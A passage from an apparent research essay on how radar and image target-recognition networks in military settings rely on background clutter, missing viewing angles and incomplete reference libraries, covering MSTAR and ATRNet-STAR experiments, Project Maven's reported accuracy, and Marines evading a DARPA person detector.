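The test is easier than it sounds because a two-degree difference has little effect on a radar image and the same individual vehicles appear in both sets. Most of the public images also come from one location. A vehicle takes up roughly 40 by 40 pixels of a 128 by 128 image, or about 10% of the area. The rest is mostly clutter, the radar echoes from the ground and vegetation around the target.

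Clutter can reveal the class if each type of vehicle stands on its own patch of ground. Suppose the T-72 tank stood on slightly wetter grass than the bulldozer, and the radar recorded both patches at 17° and again at 15°. A network could tell the two vehicles apart by the grass in both sets. Whether this happened with MSTAR is uncertain, because the details of the collection aren't public.

In an early study of the problem, *ATR of battlefield targets by SAR* (2004), Schumacher and Rosenbach compared results on MSTAR with results on a collection from the British company QinetiQ, in which vehicles were off-centre and the clutter was stronger. Schumacher and Schiller published a follow-up in 2005. According to Shaya (2026), in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, the two papers showed that several recognition methods scored highly because the clutter was identical in the training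 and test images. The researchers warned against assuming that MSTAR results would hold in real conditions.

The warnings did little to reduce MSTAR's popularity. Sixteen years after the first one, Kechagias-Stamatis and Aouf (2020), in *Automatic Target Recognition on Synthetic Aperture Radar Imagery*, still listed the background as a major flaw, because methods could score well with the target absent. Some researchers had tried to avoid the problem by cropping the images, but they cropped to different sizes and often left some ground in. Kechagias-Stamatis and Aouf also counted more than 17 versions of the standard test and more than 33 of the harder ones, which makes it difficult to compare scores between methods.

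Shaya summarises several studies that measured how much networks rely on the background. Zhou and colleagues trained a network on background clutter alone, and it classified more than 40% of images correctly, compared with 10% for guessing. Heiligers and Huizing examined a network with 97.6% accuracy and found that it relied on clutter for six of the ten classes. When Belloni and colleagues removed the clutter from the images given to a trained classifier, its accuracy fell from 98% to 33%, almost as low as when they masked the target (27%).

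This last result is hard to interpret. The classifier had not been trained on images with blank regions, so it might have failed partly because the masked images were unlike its training data. One way around this is to work out how much each region contributes to the network's output across many combinations of visible and hidden regions. Another is to train a new network on the masked images.

### Dividing a decision among target, shadow and clutter

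Li, Yang and colleagues (2023) took the first approach in *Discovering and Explaining the Non-Causality of Deep Learning in SAR ATR*. They divided each MSTAR image into the target, its shadow and the clutter. The shadow is the dark area behind the vehicle that the radar beam can't reach, and it carries information about the vehicle's shape. They then used the Shapley value, a game-theory method for dividing a team's winnings fairly among its members.

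The regions are the members of the team, and the winnings are the score the network gives to the correct class before it turns its scores into probabilities. To find the score for a given combination of regions, Li and colleagues replaced the other regions with faint random noise. Three regions make eight combinations. Invented scores show how the method works:

| Visible regions | Score for the correct class |
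|---|---|
| None | 0 |
| Shadow | 1 |
| Clutter | 3 |
| Target | 4 |
| Clutter and shadow | 5 |
| Target and shadow | 6 |
| Target and clutter | 9 |
| All three | 12 |

The number of points clutter adds to the score depends on what is already visible. It adds 3 points to an empty image, 4 to the shadow, 5 to the target and 6 to the target and shadow together. A region's Shapley value is the average of what it adds across every order of revealing the three regions. Clutter comes first in two of the six orders, last in two, second after the shadow in one and second after the target in one, so its value is (3 + 3 + 4 + 5 + 6 + 6) / 6 = 4.5. The same calculation gives 5.5 for the target and 2 for the shadow. The three values add up to the full score of 12, so clutter accounts for 37.5% of it.

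In general, for a region $i$ out of a set $N$ of regions,

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N\setminus\{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|N|-|S|-1)!}{|N|!}\,\Big[v(S\cup\{i\}) - v(S)\Big],$$

where $v(S)$ is the score when only the regions in $S$ are visible, and $|S|$ is the number of regions in $S$. The fraction is the share of all orders in which exactly the regions in $S$ come before $i$.

Li and colleagues measured clutter's share of the score in eight networks. It ranged from 27% to 50%, and in four of the networks it was larger than the target's share. The network with the largest clutter share also had the highest test accuracy (98.2%), so the problem could not be detected from test accuracy. The shares measure how much clutter contributes to the score, not the percentage of answers that would change if the clutter did.

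In one of the networks, clutter's share rose early in training, which fits the finding by Hermann and colleagues that networks favour easily available cues. For four of the ten classes, the vehicle's contribution in this network was negative, so hiding the vehicle raised the score for the correct answer on average.

Part of the explanation is brightness. The signal-to-clutter ratio compares the average pixel value of the target, $\bar{m}_{\text{target}}$, with that of the clutter, $\bar{m}_{\text{clutter}}$:

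$$\text{SCR} = 20 \log_{10}\!\left(\frac{\bar{m}_{\text{target}}}{\bar{m}_{\text{clutter}}}\right).$$

In MSTAR, each class has its own typical ratio, and the pattern is much the same at 17° and 15°. To test whether the networks used the ratio, Li and colleagues gave every image a random one between 11 and 14 decibels by making its clutter brighter or darker. Lowering a ratio from 17 to 12 decibels, for example, meant multiplying the clutter by about 1.8. Clutter's share fell, so the ratio was one of the cues. But the larger networks still relied on clutter, probably because the change left its texture intact.

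Relying on the brightness of the grass relative to the vehicle is similar to relying on the brightness of the sky. Standardising an image's overall brightness, one of the safeguards Gwern mentions, wouldn't necessarily help with MSTAR because the cue is the contrast between two parts of the image.

### Training on images without the vehicle

Shaya trained new networks on masked images. The preprint applies background-only controls to both MSTAR and a newer collection meant to replace it. It also covers missing viewing angles and incomplete reference libraries.

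The newer collection is ATRNet-STAR, which Liu and colleagues at China's National University of Defense Technology created over nearly two years. A drone-borne radar recorded 40 types of civilian vehicle in a city, at a factory, in woodland, on sandstone and on bare soil. Liu and colleagues contrast these varied scenes with the flat grass in MSTAR. The vehicles are not centred in the images. The total of 194,324 images includes each one in two coordinate systems, so Shaya worked with 97,375.

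The experiment used three versions of ConvNeXt-Small, an image network pretrained on photographs. The first was trained on whole images, the second on images with a blank square covering the vehicle, and the third on images that were blank outside that square. Each version was tested on images with the same masking as its training images. The square was the same size for every vehicle in a given test, so it didn't reveal the vehicle's size.

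Because ATRNet-STAR vehicles are off-centre, the position of the square could itself have been a clue, for instance if buses tended to be further to the left. Shaya therefore trained a fourth version on only the positions of the masked pixels. The table gives averages over three training runs.

| Test | Whole image | Background only | Vehicle only | Mask position only | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
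| MSTAR, standard test | 99.1% | 73.3% | 98.5% | not needed | 10% |
| ATRNet-STAR, familiar scenes | 90.8% | 63.3% | 87.3% | 5.2% | 2.5% |
| ATRNet-STAR, new scenes | 22.8% | 6.9% | 30.8% | 5.2% | 2.5% |

On MSTAR, the network scored 73.3% when a square 96 pixels across covered the vehicle, leaving a frame of clutter 16 pixels wide. With a 64-pixel square, it scored 74.9%. The larger square is the safer test because a long shadow can stick out from under the smaller one, and Heiligers and Huizing had reached 77.0% from shadows alone. Since accuracy hardly changed, most of the information probably came from the ground. A small network without pretraining scored 61.8% on the same frames, so the effect doesn't depend on a large pretrained model.

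On ATRNet-STAR, a network could identify vehicles from the background alone with 63.3% accuracy, about 25 times chance, despite the variety of scenes in the dataset. The position of the mask explains very little of this, since it gave only 5.2% accuracy by itself.

One likely reason is that ATRNet-STAR's standard test divides the images at random, with 70% for training and 30% for testing. Shaya notes that images of the same vehicle from neighbouring directions are near-duplicates, so a random division puts near-duplicates in both sets. Liu and colleagues also say they moved the vehicles within a scene only occasionally because of the time and cost. Many test images therefore probably show a patch of ground that also appears under the same vehicle in the training images. Vehicle type is also linked to scene, since only 11 of the 40 types appear in the woodland and on the bare soil.

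Some of the 63.3% may come from the vehicles' shadows rather than the ground. At a depression angle of 15°, a car 1.5 metres high casts a radar shadow of about 5.6 metres, or roughly 40 pixels at the stated resolution. The square on ATRNet-STAR reaches only 40 pixels from the vehicle's centre, so the end of the shadow can remain visible. Buses and lorries cast longer shadows. The experiment doesn't separate shadow from ground on this collection, so 63.3% is best read as an upper estimate of the ground's contribution.

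Background-only figures also call for caution because a network trained only on backgrounds has to use them. Its accuracy shows how much the background reveals about the class, but not how far a network trained on whole images relies on it. The vehicle alone was enough for 98.5% accuracy on MSTAR, so a network trained on whole images could in principle have scored almost as well without using the background.

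### When the scene changes

The new-scene test, one of the official ATRNet-STAR tests, shows that networks trained on whole images use the background. Networks are trained on scenes of sandstone and bare soil, then tested on scenes of the city, factory and woodland. A network trained on whole images scored 96.8% on held-out images from the training scenes but only 22.8% in the new scenes. A network given only the vehicle and its immediate surroundings scored 30.8% in the new scenes.

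The improvement appeared in all three new scenes and was much larger than the variation of about 0.8 points between training runs. Background-only accuracy dropped from 75.6% in the training scenes to 6.9% in the new ones, close to the accuracy given by the mask's position. So the background provided almost no useful information in the new scenes, but the whole-image network still used it and made more mistakes as a result. The network had two of the safeguards Gwern lists, pretraining on photographs and random changes to the training images, but they didn't prevent this.

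However, the background accounts for only a small part of the drop in accuracy. Whole-image accuracy fell by 74 points between old and new scenes, and vehicle-only accuracy still fell by 64. The new scenes also change how the vehicles themselves appear. Liu and colleagues describe how buildings and roadside trees can hide a vehicle from the radar, and how echoes from nearby trees can overlap it in the image. The "vehicle only" images also include surrounding ground. The visible square is 80 pixels across, but the typical box around a vehicle is 45 by 45, so about two-thirds of the square lies outside the box. A tighter crop might therefore show a larger effect of the background.

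### Pretraining on radar images

ConvNeXt had learned from photographs, so a network that had first learned from radar images might pay more attention to the vehicle. SARATR-X's developers trained it on about 180,000 radar images by hiding parts of each image and having the network fill them in. Shaya trained it further on the same masked and unmasked images.

| Test | Input | SARATR-X | ConvNeXt-Small |
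|---|---|---|---|
| MSTAR, standard test | Whole image | 99.1% | 99.1% |
| MSTAR, standard test | Background only | 79.2% | 73.3% |
| ATRNet-STAR, familiar scenes | Whole image | 91.3% | 90.8% |
| ATRNet-STAR, familiar scenes | Background only | 67.5% | 63.3% |
| ATRNet-STAR, new scenes | Whole image | 16.8% | 22.8% |
| ATRNet-STAR, new scenes | Vehicle only | 26.1% | 30.8% |

The two networks were almost equally accurate on whole images from familiar scenes, but SARATR-X did 4 to 6 points better with the vehicle removed. Shaya concludes that SARATR-X relies more heavily on the background. The experiment makes this likely but doesn't measure it directly, because it shows only that SARATR-X can get more class information from the background when it has nothing else to use. The preprint suggests, but doesn't test, that filling in missing parts of radar images teaches a network a lot about the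 texture of terrain.

The new-scene results are less clear. SARATR-X did worse than ConvNeXt on whole images, but better in Liu and colleagues' official results (19.5% compared with 16.5%). The ranking evidently depends on how the networks are trained. In both sets of results, radar pretraining was far from solving the problem.

Shaya is the sole author of this preprint, which has not been peer reviewed. Shaya discloses that an AI model helped write the code and text. Apart from the small network, the experiments cover two models, each trained in one way, and use only the strength of the radar echoes, not their phase. ConvNeXt scored 90.8% on the familiar-scenes test, below the official 96.0%, because it was trained on a smaller set than the official one.

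The MSTAR results are nevertheless consistent with two decades of earlier findings, and the whole-image results in new scenes fall within the range that Liu and colleagues reported. The figures for ATRNet-STAR images without the vehicle and for SARATR-X have less independent support, but the code is public, so others can check them.

### Remedies for radar data

**Cutting out the target** is the simplest remedy. Heiligers and Huizing got 97.2% on MSTAR from the target alone, almost the same as from whole images, but a practical system would have to find the target's outline first. Dong, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Background Debiased SAR Target Recognition via Causal Interventional Regularizer*, object that separating the target from the ground is complicated and can remove details of the vehicle, while cropping to a fixed size assumes that the developer knows how large the target is.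 On new scenes, Shaya's vehicle-only networks gained 8 points with ConvNeXt and 9 with SARATR-X, but people had already marked where each vehicle was.

**Swapping backgrounds** shows the network each vehicle on many kinds of ground, so that the ground doesn't help identify the vehicle. Geng and colleagues found that accuracy on MSTAR fell to 50–60% when they replaced the clutter in the test images, which is further evidence that ordinary networks use it. They then added images with swapped clutter to the training data. Li and colleagues' random brightness changes are a milder form of the same idea, but the larger networks relied on texture instead. Pasting a vehicle onto new ground changes its surroundings but can't easily reproduce a tree that hides half the vehicle or adds echoes on top of it.

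Contrastive training gives the network two versions of an image, with the same vehicle but different clutter, and penalises it if its internal features differ between the two. Peng and colleagues developed a method of this kind for radar images. Both this work and the background swapping used only MSTAR, so neither tested a vehicle that the radar had actually recorded somewhere else.

**Causal regularisation** leaves the images unchanged. Dong and colleagues add a second network that looks at the same image and produces a weight for each of the first network's features. The aim is for features of the vehicle to get large weights and features of the background small ones. Training then minimises

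$$L = L_{\text{original}} + \lambda \sum_{t=1}^{n} L^{(t)}_{\text{reweighted}},$$

where $L_{\text{original}}$ is the usual loss, each $L^{(t)}_{\text{reweighted}}$ is the loss after one set of weights has altered the features, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between them. On the standard MSTAR test, accuracy rose from 92.8% to 98.6% for one widely used network and from 95.7% to 98.2% for another. It also rose from 90.9% to 94.0% on versions of the T-72 tank that were not in the training data.

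These are real improvements in accuracy, but they are weak evidence that the network stopped using the background. Nothing in the formula specifies which features belong to the vehicle. The second network learns from the same labels as the first, and in MSTAR the grass helps to predict those labels, so large weights on features of the grass would also reduce the loss. A method that removed the shortcut might lower the MSTAR score slightly, as it did in Shaya's experiment (from 99.1% to 98.5%). Dong and colleagues report that two networks became more accurate when more of the background was masked, which suggests that grass can reduce a network's accuracy as well as increase it. But a higher score on the same grass can't show whether the network has become less prone to errors caused by the grass or better at using it to predict the label. Distinguishing the two would take a background-only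 control or a new scene.

The official ATRNet-STAR results include a few methods that might help with new scenes. Liu and colleagues tested ten networks. In new scenes, the eight that used only the strength of the echoes scored between 12.9% and 33.6%, and the two that also used their phase scored 26.1% and 29.7%. The best was HDANet, which has to mark out the vehicle in the image as well as name it. Its advantage was largest in woodland, where it scored 27.6% and none of the other seven strength-only networks scored above 6.8%. In familiar scenes, however, it scored 89.1%, compared with 96.4% for SARATR-X.

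HDANet's 33.6% accuracy is close to the 30.8% that Shaya got just by blanking out the surroundings, although the two figures are hard to compare because the training differed. Both methods still misidentified about two vehicles in three.

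## Missing angles and bad weather: the US Air Force missile test and Project Maven

A recogniser can also fail when a target appears at an angle, or in weather, that was missing from its training images. The best-known military example comes from Major General Daniel Simpson, then the US Air Force's assistant deputy chief of staff for intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance. In December 2021, he described a test of an experimental target recogniser that had worked well under perfect conditions.

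### One missile from the side, several from above

The news site Defense One reported Simpson's remarks in *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*. He said the program first received images from a sensor with an oblique view of one surface-to-surface missile, then data from another sensor looking for several missiles from nearly overhead. This time it was right "maybe about 25 percent of the time". Simpson was more worried that it "was confident that it was right 90 percent of the time". He blamed the training data, so the program had presumably learned from the oblique view.

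This is an official's summary of a test, and the Air Force published no data. Simpson didn't give the number of images or the type of sensor, and the 25% could be the share of missiles the program found or the share of its detections that were missiles. The sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed at once, so we can't tell how much of the failure came from the angle.

Later retellings have changed the story. HotHardware's *US Air Force Finds AI Brittle And Not Great At Tactical Targeting* described the missile as surface-to-air, but Defense One mentions surface-to-air missiles only as an example of something that is hard to photograph. In 2026, Air Force Times wrote that the program scored 25% "in real conditions", although Simpson had described a test.

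Missy Cummings, a researcher and former Navy aviator, told Defense One that such failures happen when training data contain too much from one viewpoint and too little from others. Makers of driverless cars can collect more data, but armed forces often have many images of one kind, such as overhead drone footage, and very few of any other.

### How confidence can stay at 90% when accuracy is 25%

The 90% figure has two possible meanings. Perhaps the program was confident about 90% of its answers. In that case, at least 65 of every 100 answers were both confident and wrong, since only 25 were right. Or perhaps 90% was the average confidence it attached to its answers, which would make it badly miscalibrated. A common measure of miscalibration is the expected calibration error. The tester sorts the answers into bins by stated confidence and calculates

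$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\,\big|\text{accuracy}_b - \text{confidence}_b\big|,$$

where $n_b$ is the number of answers in bin $b$ and $n$ is the total. A perfectly calibrated system scores 0. With an average confidence of 0.90 and an accuracy of 0.25, the error is at least 0.65, however the answers are spread over the bins.

Such a gap can arise when a cue no longer indicates what it did in training, as with the red armband. Suppose a network recognises missiles by a long, straight outline. In oblique views, 90% of missile images show this outline and so do 10% of other images. If there are equal numbers of both, 90% of the images with the outline contain a missile, and the network learns to output a confidence of 0.90. From overhead, the outline might appear in only 30% of missile images but in 90% of the others, because pipes, trailers and roofs are long and straight too. Now only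 a quarter of the images with the outline contain a missile (30 out of every 120), but the network still outputs 0.90.

These numbers are invented to match Simpson's, and nobody outside the programme knows which cues the system used. But the example shows why a confidence threshold gives little protection here. An operator who sees only detections above 0.8 would still see all of these detections, and the share that are false would have risen from 10% to 75%.

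A developer could use labelled overhead images to lower the stated confidence to 0.25. Held-out oblique images wouldn't work for this, because 0.90 is the correct confidence for them. But lowering the confidence wouldn't help find the 70% of missiles that don't show the outline from above.

### The cost of a missing angle

A second experiment by Shaya gives better evidence about the effect of angle alone than the missile test does. It used the radar images of 40 civilian vehicle types in ATRNet-STAR, taken at depression angles of 15°, 30°, 45° and 60°. Shaya trained networks on every combination of one, two or three of these angles and tested each network on the remaining angles. Each network's training set had 230 images per vehicle type, split equally among its angles, so adding an angle did not increase the amount of data.

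The table shows the networks that trained at a single angle. Guessing would give 2.5%.

| Trained at | Tested at 15° | Tested at 30° | Tested at 45° | Tested at 60° | Held-out images, training angle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15° | – | 54.6% | 41.0% | 22.4% | 88.0% |
| 30° | 58.5% | – | 71.0% | 30.0% | 87.8% |
| 45° | 47.4% | 71.9% | – | 41.6% | 89.2% |
| 60° | 29.7% | 38.7% | 49.8% | – | 82.8% |

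Across all choices of training angles, accuracy averaged 57% when the nearest training angle was 15° away, 39% at 30° and 26% at 45°. Shaya summarises this as a loss of 15 to 20 percentage points for every 15°, but the drop over the first 15° is larger. For networks trained at a single angle, accuracy fell by about 29 points over the first 15°, 19 over the next and 13 over the last.

The averages also hide large differences between equal gaps. A network trained at 30° scored 71.0% at 45°, while one trained at 45° scored only 41.6% at 60°. Shaya suggests, without having tested it, that shadows, layover and the strongest echoes change fastest at steep angles. Layover is a distortion in which the top of an object appears shifted towards the radar because it is nearer to the radar than the base. For an object of height $h$ seen at depression angle $\delta$ on flat ground,

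$$\text{shadow length} = \frac{h}{\tan\delta}, \qquad \text{layover shift} = h\tan\delta.$$

Layover fits the explanation, but shadow length does not. For a car 1.5 metres high, the shadow shrinks by 3.0 metres between 15° and 30° but by only 0.6 metres between 45° and 60°. The layover shift grows by 0.5 metres over the first interval and 1.1 metres over the second.

Adding training angles did not help when the gap between the test angle and the nearest training angle stayed the same. At a gap of 15°, networks trained on one, two and three angles averaged 57.9%, 57.5% and 56.3%. Adding a more distant angle could lower the score. A network trained at 30° scored 71.0% when tested at 45°, but one trained on the same number of images split between 15° and 30° scored 63.9%, because it had half as many images from 30°, the angle that mattered most.

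Collecting training images at more than one angle can make the gaps smaller. Among the networks trained at a single angle, the best worst-case accuracy was 41.6%, for training at 45°. Training at 15° and 60° left no unseen angle below 56.9%, although accuracy on held-out images from the training angles was only 72.6%. A force that knows how its aircraft will approach should concentrate its images there, while one that doesn't would do better to spread them out. With much more data at every angle, spreading the images might no longer reduce accuracy at the training angles, but Shaya did not test this.

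### When the library has images of some vehicles but not others

In practice, a reference library, the collection of labelled images of known vehicles, covers most vehicles at most angles but has a few gaps. Shaya's third experiment simulated this with forty vehicle types. Thirty had 115 images at a first angle and 115 at a second, while the other ten had all 230 at the first angle. The test used images from the second angle, and Shaya ran it four times so that each type was once among the ten without second-angle images in the library.

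| First angle → test angle | No vehicle has images at the test angle | Ten missing vehicles, when the other 30 have images | The other 30 vehicles | Missing vehicles' images labelled as one of the 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30° → 45° | 71.0% | 68.6% | 85.6% | 26.4% |
| 15° → 45° | 41.0% | 28.7% | 81.1% | 68.7% |
| 15° → 60° | 22.4% | 9.0% | 68.6% | 89.5% |

At the 45° gap, accuracy on the missing vehicles fell from 22.4% to 9.0% when the network also had images of other vehicles at the test angle. Nothing else changed, including the number of images of the missing vehicles.

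Shaya's explanation is that the look of the angle becomes a cue to the class. In the training data for the last row, ten missing vehicles account for 2,300 of the 5,750 images at 15° and none of the 3,450 images at 60°. A network that has learned these proportions weighs an image as follows:

$$\frac{P(\text{missing}\mid\text{image})}{P(\text{other}\mid\text{image})} = \frac{P(\text{missing}\mid\text{angle})}{P(\text{other}\mid\text{angle})} \times \frac{P(\text{details}\mid\text{missing, angle})}{P(\text{details}\mid\text{other, angle})}.$$

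The details are whatever the image shows of the vehicle itself. At 15°, the first fraction on the right is 2,300/3,450, or 0.67, so the details can easily change the result. At 60° it is zero, and no details can change the result. A real network only approximates this calculation, which is why it still got 9% right. When the training data has no images of any vehicle at 60°, the network can't learn to associate that angle with one group of vehicles. It then relies only on the details, which differ from those in the training images but are still a better guide than a misleading angle.

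The errors fit this explanation. At the 45° gap, 98% of the wrong answers named one of the 30 vehicles with images at that angle (89.5 of 91.0 points). If the errors had been random, the share would have been 77%. At the 15° gap, the actual share was 84%.

The partly filled library is still better on average. If all vehicles are equally common, adding 60° images of 30 of them raises overall accuracy at that angle from about 22% to about 54%. A held-out test drawn from the library would not expose the problem either, because the library has no 60° images of the other vehicles to test on.

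The gaps in a military library are unlikely to be random. An army can photograph its own vehicles from every side, but must rely on whatever images it can get of an opponent's newest ones. If Shaya's result applies to military recognisers, they would tend to misidentify a new enemy vehicle as a well-photographed one, possibly a friendly one. They could also misidentify a rarely photographed civilian lorry as a military vehicle.

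Shaya describes these errors as confident identifications, but the experiment's results show only which vehicle the network chose and include no confidence scores. It is therefore unclear how many of the errors a confidence threshold would have caught.

### Project Maven in jungle and snow

Gaps in weather and terrain are harder to measure than gaps in angle, and most of the public evidence comes from Project Maven. The Pentagon started Maven in 2017 to find objects in drone video, because it was collecting more footage than its analysts could watch. According to Pentagon figures published by Bloomberg in 2024, Maven was about 60% accurate, compared with 84% for human analysts, and its accuracy fell below 30% in poor conditions.

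Accounts of the Bloomberg report differ on what these figures measure. The Kyiv Independent and the Brennan Center, an American law and policy institute, say the task was identifying a tank and the poor conditions were snow. Air Force Times refers more broadly to objects and to bad weather or poor visibility. The Brennan Center gives 60% as the rate in good weather, but Air Force Times gives it as the overall rate. If it is the overall rate, Maven must have scored higher than 60% in good weather.

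The task was probably identifying tanks, since two of the three accounts specify tanks. None of the accounts gives the number of images or a figure for human analysts in snow. Analysts may find tanks harder to recognise in snow too, so subtracting 30% from 84% would not be a fair comparison.

The figures also don't measure how often Maven mistook something else for a tank. *Point, click, destroy* (2026), a review of Bloomberg journalist Katrina Manson's book on Maven, reports that long after its deployment in Ukraine, Maven still made ten incorrect detections for every square kilometre it assessed. If an area of 100 square kilometres held 50 tanks and Maven found 60% of them, operators would receive 30 correct detections and 1,000 incorrect ones, a precision of about 3%. The number of tanks is invented, but precision would be low for any plausible number.

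Early reports of Project Maven's accuracy differ. Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* reports that the first algorithm identified people, vehicles and types of building with about 80% accuracy a week after combat trials began. Kraus (2026), in *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, another review of Manson's book, reports that Maven's early detections in Somalia were wrong more than half the time. These figures could both be true if the first covers objects the algorithm had to name and the second covers everything it flagged. The special operators in Somalia found the software useless at first and disconnected it.

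Accuracy fell sharply when the setting changed. Manson told The Wire China that algorithms that had become good enough in the desert dropped to 30% or lower in the Philippines, where the background was mostly green and the objects were different. *Point, click, destroy* puts the earlier success rate in Afghanistan at 70%. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, the algorithms failed to recognise tanks, or any objects in snow. They also couldn't tell an intact tank from one with its turret blown off, so they couldn't help assess damage. Detection scores fell to between 10% and 30%.

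The Maven team then collected satellite images of the Russian tanks lined up on the road to Kyiv and had its suppliers retrain the algorithms. *Inside the Pentagon’s AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026) mentions that companies including Microsoft and Amazon retrained algorithms overnight. Scores began to recover, though Manson told The Wire China that this took time and gave no final figure.

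The recovery after retraining suggests that part of the problem was a gap in the training data, as it was with Stein and colleagues' camouflaged vehicles. Retraining would have helped less if the snow had hidden the tanks. But training on images of a column of tanks on a road may introduce a new shortcut. A network could learn to look for the road or the next tank in the line, and miss a single tank at the edge of a wood.

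Manson also said that the Maven team lacked a human baseline and struggled to tell whether the algorithms were better or worse than people. The 84% for analysts therefore probably comes from one test and isn't a general measure of human performance.

Air Force Times was still using the 2024 figures in 2026, and more recent statements about accuracy are mostly qualitative. In 2023 the Pentagon began a large effort to collect images of Chinese vessels, and by 2025 Maven's algorithms could sometimes recognise a Chinese destroyer. According to Manson, accuracy is still "not where anyone would want it to be", and a drop of ocean spray on a boat's only camera can disrupt tracking. She told Bateman that automatic target recognition on drones had not been successful. The director of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which runs much of Maven's image analysis, told The Cipher Brief that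 latency, which is a measure of speed rather than accuracy, had improved by 80% in a year.

The name "Maven" has also become ambiguous. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* distinguishes the Maven Smart System, a platform that combines and displays many sources of data, from the AI models that label objects in images. Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (2026) reports that all US combatant commands now use the platform and that the Pentagon is extending it to logistics and budgeting. The 60% figure applies only to the image models from 2024 or earlier.

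Shabibi (2026), in *Maven's dawn*, found no evidence that Maven's early use in Somalia reduced harm to civilians. Civilian deaths do not measure recognition accuracy either, because a strike can kill civilians even when the recogniser has named every object correctly. Air Force Times cites the 60% figure in an article about the US strike on a school in Minab, Iran, which killed at least 168 people in February 2026. Former military officials attribute that strike to outdated data that people had supplied about the site, which would not be a recognition failure.

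### Filling the gaps with simulated images

Nobody can photograph every vehicle at every angle and in every kind of weather, so developers increasingly generate the missing images. For radar, they start with a 3D model of the vehicle. A program calculates how radar pulses would bounce off it and turns the echoes into an image from any angle. The model may leave out dents, mud, open hatches and loose equipment, and the program has to simplify how materials reflect radar pulses.

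Artificial images can help with ordinary photographs, as Stein and colleagues showed by adding artificial camouflage to their training set. Shaya suggests filling gaps in a library with simulated radar images, but warns that they still differ from measured ones and would need their own controls.

A suitable control would train networks with real images, simulated images or no images of the missing views, and test them all on real images. Shaya's experiments give a rough range for the results. At 60°, accuracy was 22.4% when no vehicle had training images at that angle and 68.6% for vehicles with 115 real ones. The more the simulated images raised accuracy from the lower figure towards the higher one, the more useful they would be.

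How a developer adds simulated images also matters. Suppose 30 of 40 vehicles have real images at 60° and the developer simulates only the other ten. Any visible trace of the simulator at that angle would then always indicate one of those ten. In the field every image is real, so the network would again favour the other 30. Simulating all 40 vehicles at 60° would weaken this shortcut but not remove it, because a real training image at 60° would still always show one of the 30.

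### Rejecting images and deferring to an analyst

Shaya's networks had to choose one of 40 names for every image, but a system can instead be allowed to give no name. The simplest version withholds an answer when the highest class probability is below a threshold. This fails if confidence stays high even when the answer is wrong, as Simpson said it did. Another version compares the network's internal features for a new image with those for the training images and rejects the image if they are too far apart.

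Rejection always involves a trade-off. Suppose 50 of 1,000 vehicles are of unfamiliar types, and the check rejects 80% of these but also 10% of the familiar ones. It would send 135 images to an analyst, 95 of them showing familiar vehicles, and miss ten unfamiliar ones. A stricter check would catch more of those ten but add to the analyst's workload.

This kind of check is most likely to work when the whole image looks new, as it might have in the missile test. The partly filled library is harder because the network has seen the vehicle at other angles and other vehicles at that angle, so only the combination is new. Stale cues are harder still, because a civilian in a red jacket may look just like the people in red in the training data, with nothing unusual to detect. The check also can't determine whether the object in a rejected image is dangerous. It could be a new missile launcher or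 farm machinery.

Shaya proposes a rule that uses the sensor's records instead of the network's confidence. The depression angle of a new image is normally known. For each candidate vehicle, the system finds the closest angle in the library and sends the image to an analyst if the gap is large. A rule like this would have flagged every overhead image in Simpson's test if the library held only oblique views.

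With a partly filled library, the rule's result depends on which vehicles count as candidates. If the only candidate is the vehicle the network names, the rule misses most of the errors on the missing vehicles. At the 45° gap, the network misidentified 89.5% of the missing vehicles' images as a vehicle that did have images at that angle. The gap for that vehicle is zero, so the rule would accept the answer. It would flag the other 10.5%, but the network identified most of those correctly. If all 40 vehicles are candidates, every image at 60° has ten candidates with a large gap, so the analyst has to check every one of those images.

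A shortlist of vehicles that might be in the area would be a reasonable compromise. It would have to come from other intelligence, since the network tends to rank the missing vehicles too low. Shaya did not test the rule, and the experiments don't show exactly where to set the limit, because even the smallest gap they include, 15°, greatly reduces accuracy. Weather would need a different rule, since there is no simple scale for how much fresh snow differs from the mud in the training images.

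Deferring also assumes that the analyst will examine the image carefully. In the Maven figures, analysts were wrong 16% of the time. Kraus cites an officer in Manson's book who described approving the algorithm's conclusions in quick succession: "Accept. Accept. Accept." A drone whose radio link is jammed can't pass an image to anyone, so its designers must decide beforehand what it does with a target it can't identify.

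## Adversarial tests: Marines against a person detector and computed camouflage on ships

Unlike Simpson's missile test and Maven's failure in snow, an adversarial test involves an opponent that tries to fool the software. The opponent may be a person acting in front of the sensor or a program that computes a pattern to put on the target.

### Eight Marines and a person detector

The best-known test of this kind comes from Squad X, a DARPA programme that developed autonomous systems and software to help infantry squads sense people approaching them. Paul Scharre describes the test in his book *Four Battlegrounds* (2023), based on an interview with Phil Root of DARPA. Task & Purpose's *Marines outwitted an AI security camera by hiding in a cardboard box* retells Scharre's account.

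For six days, engineers trained a person detector on a squad of Marines walking around in front of it. On the seventh day, Root made the test a game that a Marine could win by touching the robot undetected. Two Marines somersaulted for 300 metres, two hid under a cardboard box, and another stripped a fir tree and held it in front of him. According to Root, none of the eight Marines was detected. The retelling doesn't include how the other three approached.

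This is an official's anecdote, with no measured error rate, no count of false alarms, and no control run in which Marines simply walked up to the robot on the seventh day. Without that control, we can't rule out that the detector was working badly that day, although the story implies that it could detect people who walked.

The detector probably relied on the outline of an upright, walking person, and perhaps on the way walkers move. Nearly every image of a person in its training data would have had these cues, so training would have done little to teach the network to recognize people in other postures. Root made a similar point to Scharre: "A human when walking looks different than a human standing." But nobody seems to have tested which cue the network used.

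Some of the disguises were harder for the detector than others. A somersaulting Marine is in full view, so training images of people rolling, crawling and crouching would probably have helped. A Marine under a box is completely hidden. A human guard would still be suspicious, because boxes don't normally approach, but a detector that judges one image at a time can't register that the box is moving. If the engineers had added pictures of occupied boxes labelled "person", the network might have learned to flag every cardboard box in the street. The detector would need to track movement, which means changing its design as well as its training data. The fir tree falls between these two cases, since parts of the Marine may have been visible around it.

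A held-out test would not have revealed any of this, because images set aside from the six days would also have shown people walking. Even a new collection, with other Marines in another town, would have shown mostly people walking unless someone had asked them to do something else.

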